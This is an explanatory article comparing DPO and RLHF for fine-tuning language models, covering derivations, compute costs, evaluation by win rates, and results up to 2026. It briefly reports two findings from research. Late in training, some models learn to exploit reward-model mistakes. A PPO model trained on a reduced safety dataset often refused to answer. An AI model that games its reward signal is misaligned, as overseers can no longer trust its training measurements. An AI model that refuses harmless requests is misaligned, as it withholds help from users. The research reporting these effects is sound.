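# Direct preference optimisation versus reinforcement learning from human feedback: which gives better outputs?

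## How the two methods train a model and how their outputs are compared

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for adjusting a large language model to give answers that people prefer. Both start from judgements in which somebody compared two answers to the same request and marked one as better. RLHF uses these judgements to train a second network, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

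OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) remains the standard description of the method. DPO followed in May 2023, when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single simple loss could achieve the same goal. Many groups were then struggling to reproduce an RLHF pipeline at all, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether DPO's outputs are as good as RLHF's, and some think the training data, the tuning and the starting model matter more than the choice between the two methods.

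### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers who use reinforcement learning call the model that writes the answers the policy.

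Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such examples for InstructGPT, and the resulting dataset covered some 13,000 prompts. Both RLHF and DPO usually start from the fine-tuned model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the model.

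The next step is to collect preference pairs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking produces many comparisons quickly, since nine answers yield 36 pairs, and people generally find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. But any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy.

To get from noisy verdicts to scores, both methods normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between two scores sets the chance that a person prefers the first answer to the second:

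$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, and DPO's derivation depends on this.

The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, but a group's preferences may not. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, which is a problem for both RLHF and DPO.

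### RLHF step by step

To make a reward model, developers typically take the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to give the chosen answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed verdict, so a lower value means a better fit. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose verdicts they had trained on, and 69.6% of those of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate.

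The second stage changes the policy. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable, or end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

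Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts, which need no human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. At every token, the training code also compares the policy's log-probability with the reference model's and subtracts $\beta$ times the difference from the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make better-than-expected answers more likely and worse ones less likely. The updated policy answers the next batch, and training can run for thousands of batches or more.

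The early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for that adjustment. PPO trains another network, called the critic or value network, to predict how much reward will follow from a partly written answer. Comparing this prediction with the outcome gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, but it limits the incentive to change them through clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, an update gains nothing more from raising a favoured token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the policy wrote the answer. Keeping updates small helps prevent a batch that scored well by chance from changing the model too much.

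Two later algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), do not use a critic. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each with the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three from the best answer's score, which gives an advantage of 4. GRPO subtracts the average of all four and divides by their standard deviation, which gives about 1.6. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. In their usual forms, both algorithms give every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate one for each token.

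### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective above and considered its exact solution, supposing that one could set the probability of every answer freely. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Substituting that and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

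Here $w$ is the reference model's distribution with each answer weighted by its reward. These weighted values do not add up to one, so they need dividing by their total, the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After that division, the expression is a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore

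$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Researchers knew this result before DPO, but could not train with it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible 100-token answers has more than 500 digits.

DPO's contribution was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

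$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one leaves a loss that a computer can evaluate:

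$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The answer's log-ratio, $\rho_\theta(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The formula is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which researchers call the implicit reward. The algebra describes an ideal policy, and researchers disagree about whether a real network trained on a limited set of pairs reaches the same policy as it would under RLHF.

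For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and that for one pair of answers the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The model's probability that the chosen answer is preferred is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. Before training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

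In the next update, DPO pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight of this push is the probability the model gives to the wrong order, here 0.38, multiplied by $\beta$, so a pair that the model already orders correctly and confidently has almost no effect.

The loss depends heavily on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation, and at that value the same two log-ratios give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08, so the loss does little to push the model further from the reference. At 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22 to give a probability of 0.9. That is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over all its tokens. Lambert points out that in DPO the dataset and $\beta$ together fix where the policy should end up, while an RLHF run measures the divergence on fresh samples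 and can adjust the penalty during training.

### What each method costs

PPO-based RLHF keeps at least four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put its memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 220 gigabytes, even when processing one example at a time. RLOO and GRPO remove the critic. Offline DPO also removes the reward model, leaving only the policy and the reference model. A developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then unload it.

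Sampling also takes time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a PPO run in which a typical training step took 582 seconds, including 181 to generate answers, 160 to update the policy and 151 to update the critic. These figures don't include a separate pass through a reward model. DPO on a fixed dataset needs only the policy update and some forward passes, which take less compute.

Both methods can learn from the same set of labelled pairs. RLHF can also use prompts without labelled pairs, because its reward model can score any new answer, while plain DPO cannot train on such prompts.

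### Offline, online and whose feedback

DPO as described in the 2023 paper is offline, meaning the answers and the preferences between them are collected before training starts. Often a different model wrote the answers. The DPO loss does not require offline data. In online DPO, the current policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, a reward model or other judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that new pair.

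Online and offline DPO are two ends of a continuum. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it with one number, $s$, where the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights every $s$ training updates. This number is 1 for online DPO and infinite for offline DPO, which never updates that model. The team also tested "semi-online" versions with $s$ set to 5, 10 and 100. Less frequent updates make it easier to generate answers in parallel.

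| Method | Networks involved | Who writes the training answers | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | Any model or person, beforehand | Stored verdicts on pairs |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference, reward model or judge | The policy during training | New verdicts on new pairs |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, critic | The policy during training | Reward-model scores |
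| RLHF with GRPO or RLOO | Policy, reference, reward model | The policy, several answers per prompt | Reward-model scores |

Published studies use these labels loosely. Lanchantin and colleagues count online DPO among reinforcement learning methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists InstructGPT's optimisation as offline in a comparison table, presumably because most of the human comparisons predated the PPO stage, although PPO itself trained on newly written answers throughout. A finding that "DPO" matched or lost to "RLHF" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the answers and when. Despite its name, online DPO with a reward model resembles RLHF in that it trains on the policy's own answers and relies on the same kind of scorer.

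Human judgements are expensive, so many projects have a language model compare the answers instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Srivastava and Aggarwal cite an experiment in which a model trained this way won 53% of summarisation comparisons against one trained on human feedback, and 50% on helpful dialogue. DPO can also use AI judgements. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model chooses between two newly generated answers at every training iteration. Lanchantin and colleagues also used no new human labels. They used a reward model to rank answers to everyday requests. For mathematics, they used a program to check each final answer, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

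### Three ways of calling one model's outputs better

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Most later studies use a language model as the judge, known as an LLM judge. Researchers can compare two trained models directly or compare each with a common baseline, as in AlpacaEval 2, which uses 805 prompts. In MT-Bench, a smaller chat test, the judge gives a mark out of ten.

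A win rate depends on the judge and on the instructions the judge is given. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from a DPO model and a PPO model. DPO won 47% of the time when GPT-4 was told to judge only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when it was also told to consider conciseness, so the added instruction changed which method won more often. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time.

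When questions have right answers, researchers can measure accuracy without using a judge. Lanchantin and colleagues had each model attempt every problem in their mathematics tests 50 times and reported the average share of correct final answers, with its standard error. Unit tests can check computer code in a similar way. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation is clear, and much of the preference data behind RLHF and DPO concerns such requests.

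The third measure is the training objective itself. A policy can often gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so comparing rewards is fair only at equal KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how strongly each run held the policy to the reference model. After every 100 steps they plotted the average reward against the divergence, and a higher curve meant a better method. They could measure the true reward because it came from a sentiment classifier, which had also produced all the preference labels. No such function exists for ordinary chat. Researchers can still draw the curve with a learned reward model, but it then shows how efficiently each method raised that model's score, which can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

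## The view that DPO is as good as RLHF

The case for DPO starts from the objective it shares with RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent the same preferences as RLHF without a separate reward model. Any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model correspond to the implicit reward of some policy, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Supporters argue that if both methods have the same target, the one with fewer parts that can fail should get at least as close to it.

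Reinforcement learning needs some of its extra parts to handle the partition function, $Z(x)$, which cancels out of the DPO loss. $Z(x)$ doesn't affect which policy is best, but leaving it out of PPO can make updates vary a lot from one batch to the next. PPO's critic can learn to compensate, though critics are often hard to train. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

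The proof covers only what a policy could represent, so the case also depends on experiments.

### The experiments of 2023

DPO won most clearly in the film-review test. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, on film reviews. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive continuation in every pair. The runs included DPO with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with target divergences between 3 and 12.

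DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores, so a faulty reward model cannot explain the gap. PPO optimised the correct reward less efficiently, either because reinforcement learning is harder or because the team could have tuned it better. The test also suited offline DPO because the reference model had written all the answers in the training pairs.

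For summarisation, the team started both methods from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They trained on Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries, collected by an earlier project. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%, which was PPO's best result. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The team had barely tuned $\beta$, so more tuning might have improved DPO's results.

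The 58% human preference for DPO's summaries comes from 272 judgements by volunteers at Stanford, where most of the team worked. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, giving a range of 52% to 64%. The range should be slightly wider because the study assigned two people to each pair of summaries. The two agreed only 65% of the time.

The same two models then summarised news articles, which were not part of either model's preference training. In GPT-4's comparisons, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels, which might have been expected to help it with new material.

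The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence, because it had no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the original Pythia. They instead compared DPO with "best of 128", in which a fine-tuned model wrote 128 answers and a reward model chose one, as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as this or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

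Best of 128 is a demanding baseline, but it isn't RLHF. GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge of some of these conversations. It preferred a reference answer of "11" to the question "what is 7 plus 2" over a rambling DPO answer that included the correct total. Of the three tasks, only summarisation therefore compared DPO with a working PPO model on real human preferences, and DPO's advantage there was modest.

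### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Two chat models released later in 2023 did more to popularise DPO. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) described a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr's DPO stage needed no human labels, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On the original AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%.

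Zephyr, a small DPO model, had roughly matched an RLHF model ten times its size, but the two differed in much more than the algorithm. Zephyr started from Mistral 7B, a stronger base model for its size than the RLHF model's base, Llama 2. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. Its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The team used the top-rated answer as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. GPT-4 also judged both chat tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warned that it favours models trained on its own output.

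Their experiments with individual training steps show how much DPO contributed. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, already close to Llama 2 Chat. One pass of DPO over the preference data raised this to 7.00, and the final model had three passes. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on the top-rated answers lowered the score to 6.19, so the gain came from comparing good answers with worse ones, not just from seeing more good answers. On AlpacaEval, though, one pass of DPO raised the win rate only from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the margin of error. Mistral's own chat model, which had no preference training, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Llama 2 Chat.

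The paper also compared Zephyr with Xwin-LM, a family of models trained with PPO on AI feedback. The 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM scored 6.19 on MT-Bench and had a win rate of 87.8% on AlpacaEval, both lower than Zephyr's results. But it was built on Llama 2, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the base model.

The Tülu 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, share their base models with Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, which were trained with RLHF. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on about 326,000 examples, then applied DPO with Zephyr's preference data and settings. They described the largest model as the first stable demonstration of DPO at 70 billion parameters. They did not train an RLHF version themselves, but they tested the Llama 2 Chat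 models too.

| Size | Tülu 2 before DPO | Tülu 2 after DPO | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| 13B | 78.9% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| 70B | 86.6% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

These are AlpacaEval win rates. DPO improved Tülu 2's score at every size and brought it within about two points of Meta's models, but it overtook them only at 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM, trained with PPO, reached 95.8%. Such small differences are consistent with DPO matching RLHF, but Meta used different training data and put a lot of effort into safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

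Results on other tests were more mixed. At 7 billion parameters, DPO barely changed Tülu 2's MT-Bench score, which went from 6.30 to 6.27, even though it raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 11 points and made its answers about 15% longer. At 70 billion parameters, the DPO-trained model had the best MT-Bench score of any open model at the time. But DPO lowered its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average across all the team's tests by 1.7 points.

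Ivison and colleagues also measured how often models produced toxic text when given prompts designed to elicit it. The rate was 64% for Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it for safety, and zero for Llama 2 Chat. DPO probably did not cause Zephyr's high rate, since it reduced the rate for the smallest Tülu 2 model from 7% to 0.5%.

Both projects showed that a team without human annotators or a reinforcement learning system could build a competitive chatbot, but neither showed that DPO produces better answers than RLHF would have from the same model and data. The next generation of Tülu models also used DPO. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the DPO stage took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model.

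### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have compared the methods from a common starting point and searched for good settings for each. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation and Anthropic dialogue tasks. For each algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and a third setting that depended on the algorithm.

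They then used reward models of two sizes to measure how often each trained model beat the supervised fine-tuned model it had started from. "REINFORCE with baseline" is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that, like RLOO, subtracts an expected reward from each answer's score.

| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
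| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

DPO beat PPO by 8 to 11 points in all four columns. It did better than GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline in some comparisons and worse in others, but most of these differences are too small to mean much, because each win rate comes from only 200 prompts and has a margin of error of about seven points. Spangher and colleagues also estimated that their judge was right only 70% of the time. DPO was more consistent than its variant IPO, which they also named among the best algorithms but which barely broke even with the starting model on dialogue, winning 48% to 51% of the time.

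However, this study used online DPO. Its results support the view that DPO's loss function can compete with reinforcement learning when both use newly generated answers, but they provide little evidence about whether offline DPO, the version used for Zephyr and Tülu 2, can do the same.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested offline DPO directly in *Ultra-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by each of the main methods, in separate runs on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and on UltraFeedback. GPT-5.2 compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The team also scored the HH-RLHF answers with Skywork, a reward model that none of the methods had used in training.

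| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF Skywork score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% ± 1.8 | 7.5 | 69.3% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 8.2 | 73.3% |
| RLOO | 84.6% ± 1.2 | 8.6 | 70.6% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% ± 0.8 | 10.4 | 77.9% |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds. On HH-RLHF, offline DPO was level with RLOO and about three points ahead of PPO and GRPO. With so few runs and so much variation between them, that lead could be due to chance. DPO's own results hardly varied, which fits its reputation for stability.

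Among models trained on UltraFeedback, all three RLHF algorithms in the table scored higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO had the largest lead, at 4.6 points with the length correction and 5.1 without it. The uncorrected lead is probably real, since it is just over twice its standard error, assuming the two win rates are independent. PPO's uncorrected lead of 3.4 points is less certain, and RLOO's was close to zero.

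On HH-RLHF, Skywork gave offline DPO's answers the lowest average in the table, although GPT-5.2 had rated them among the best. The conclusion about DPO therefore depends on which judge is used. He and colleagues concluded that the two families perform comparably, with "neither holding a consistent edge."

They repeated part of the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a newer preference dataset, HelpSteer3. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of 65.8% over the starting model, against 63.2% for RLOO and 62.6% for GRPO. These differences are small for a test of 1,000 prompts, but DPO was again competitive with the RLHF methods. The team did not run PPO in this setting.

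DPO also used the least compute. On HH-RLHF it took 18.7 GPU-hours, compared with 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, not counting the supervised fine-tuning that all of them shared. It used less than GRPO only because it needs no reward model, which took 12.5 GPU-hours to train. GRPO's policy training took slightly less time than DPO's. A developer who already has a good reward model would therefore save little compute by choosing DPO over GRPO, at least on this task.

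### What happens as DPO moves further from the reference model

A win rate depends on how far the developer lets each model move from the reference model, so He and colleagues also trained models with offline DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF, using a range of KL penalties. When the trained model stayed close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at a similar KL divergence. This matches the result of the 2023 film-review experiment, which used a much smaller model and a less realistic task. As the divergence grew, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, while GRPO's kept rising throughout the range the team tested.

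The DPO model was still learning from its training data when its own answers began to get worse. It kept getting better at predicting which of two stored answers people preferred, as measured on pairs held back from training.

He and colleagues attribute this to where each method gets its feedback. DPO learns from human verdicts, but only on the two stored answers to each prompt. Those verdicts are a good guide while the policy stays close to the reference model, but as it moves further away, it produces answers unlike any in the dataset. If it develops a fault that appears in neither stored answer, such as inventing references, the loss does not directly penalise that fault. GRPO samples the policy's current answers and scores them with a reward model, so it can penalise the fault if the reward model detects it.

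Rafailov and colleagues had seen a slight drop late in their own dialogue training and asked whether it was over-optimisation. The later result suggests that it may have been. Still, the decline need not hurt a carefully trained DPO model, because a developer can check win rates to choose $\beta$ and stop training near the peak. In the run that He and colleagues used to measure costs, DPO peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%. The problem is more serious for someone who relies on the accuracy of DPO's rankings, because that accuracy would not have shown the decline.

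RLHF also had a problem at large divergences. He and colleagues checked how often each model's implicit reward agreed with human verdicts on held-out pairs. For the methods that trained against a reward model, including online DPO, agreement eventually fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The team took this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. GRPO's win rate had not yet fallen in the range they tested, but the judge was GPT-5.2 rather than a person.

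### Weak baselines, rival methods and small models

One objection is that PPO is hard to tune, and a badly tuned PPO model makes DPO look good. The public PPO model that failed in the 2023 dialogue experiment shows how badly PPO can go wrong. Spangher and colleagues varied three settings when they tuned PPO, including the sampling temperature, but not the clipping range or the critic's settings. They acknowledged that concentrating on one algorithm might have produced a better result than their broad survey. In another study, He and colleagues made several changes to stabilise PPO, including training the critic for 50 steps before updating the policy, but PPO still varied more between runs than any other method they compared.

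The objection is weaker for comparisons with GRPO and RLOO, which have no critic to tune. Online DPO was level with GRPO in the 2025 study, and offline DPO was level with or ahead of both GRPO and RLOO on two of the three datasets in the 2026 study. Poor PPO tuning could therefore explain much of the evidence that DPO is *better* than RLHF, but most of the evidence that it is *as good* would remain. Supporters of DPO can also reply that a method that works with little tuning will often give better results in practice, even if an expert could do better with PPO.

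He and colleagues had a different incentive from the inventors of DPO, because they wanted to show that their own method, Ultra-DPO, beat everything else. They had no obvious reason to favour DPO or RLHF, which were both baselines, and this makes their comparison of the two more trustworthy. But they also had little reason to get the best out of either. They searched over learning rates and $\beta$ for every baseline, trying up to 24 combinations for DPO and 15 for each of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, so DPO may have had a slight advantage.

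Ultra-DPO's higher scores suggest that neither baseline had reached the limit of what the data allowed. The method keeps the DPO loss on human preferences and adds a small term that uses the policy's implicit reward to score its new answers. Supporters of DPO may find it encouraging that the method needs no separate reward model, but it does need fresh samples during training, as RLHF does. It is also sensitive to the new term's weight. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.05 cut the final win rate from 87.8% to 54.9%.

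The objection that DPO may not match RLHF in larger models is harder to answer. In all the direct comparisons described here, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the one in the film-review experiment had fewer than a billion. Tülu 2 and its successor show that DPO trains reliably at 70 billion parameters. But the evidence that it matches RLHF at that size comes from comparing Tülu 2 with Llama 2 Chat and Xwin-LM, which other teams trained on different data.

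## The view that RLHF gives better outputs

Two studies from 2024 compared the methods on models with more than 8 billion parameters, and both favoured RLHF. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained models with up to 34 billion parameters and concluded that PPO beat DPO in every experiment. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller lead for PPO with a 13-billion-parameter model.

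OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO to build ChatGPT and Claude, but many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether DPO was better or whether academic researchers were getting less out of PPO than they could.

### Dialogue and safety

The first comparison used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data. The team tested PPO, offline DPO and iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that collects new preference pairs in rounds. They scored the outputs with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training. The supervised fine-tuned model averaged 0.53, compared with 0.61 after offline DPO, 0.68 after iterative DPO and 0.72 after PPO.

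GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. It preferred PPO's answer 42 times and offline DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. The team showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, leaving out the ties, would occur about one time in five. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28. Human judges preferred PPO to offline DPO by 45% to 29%, a somewhat wider margin, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

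The second comparison concerned safety. The SafeRLHF dataset has more than 30,000 pairs of answers, with separate verdicts on which was more helpful and which was safer. Xu and colleagues merged the verdicts by counting the more helpful answer as better if both were safe, and the safer one as better otherwise. They scored the results with two models released with the dataset, measuring helpfulness relative to Beaver, a chatbot from the dataset's creators.

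| Pairs used in training | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe answers | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Leaving out pairs with two unsafe answers | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO was far ahead on both measures when both methods trained on all the pairs. The paper's main results, though, compare PPO from the first row with DPO from the last. In that comparison both models were safe, and PPO was about 4.5 points more helpful. But the smaller dataset contained no pairs that taught the model to prefer the more helpful of two safe answers. When PPO trained on the same reduced set, its model often refused to answer and was much less helpful than DPO's. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety, slightly above PPO, but its helpfulness score was −2.96.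 PPO made better use of the full dataset, but the size of its lead in helpfulness depended heavily on which pairs each method received.

### Competitive programming

PPO's largest wins came on programming problems, where the team used Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. The APPS dataset has problems at three levels of difficulty, each with tests that check whether a program works. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests determined which were correct. If none was, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

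The scores below are the share of problems that a model solved with at least one of five attempts.

| Code Llama size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
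| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO did not help the smallest model, but its benefit grew with size, and at 34 billion parameters it more than doubled the score on competition problems. If that pattern held elsewhere, most comparisons would underestimate what RLHF can do because they use small models.

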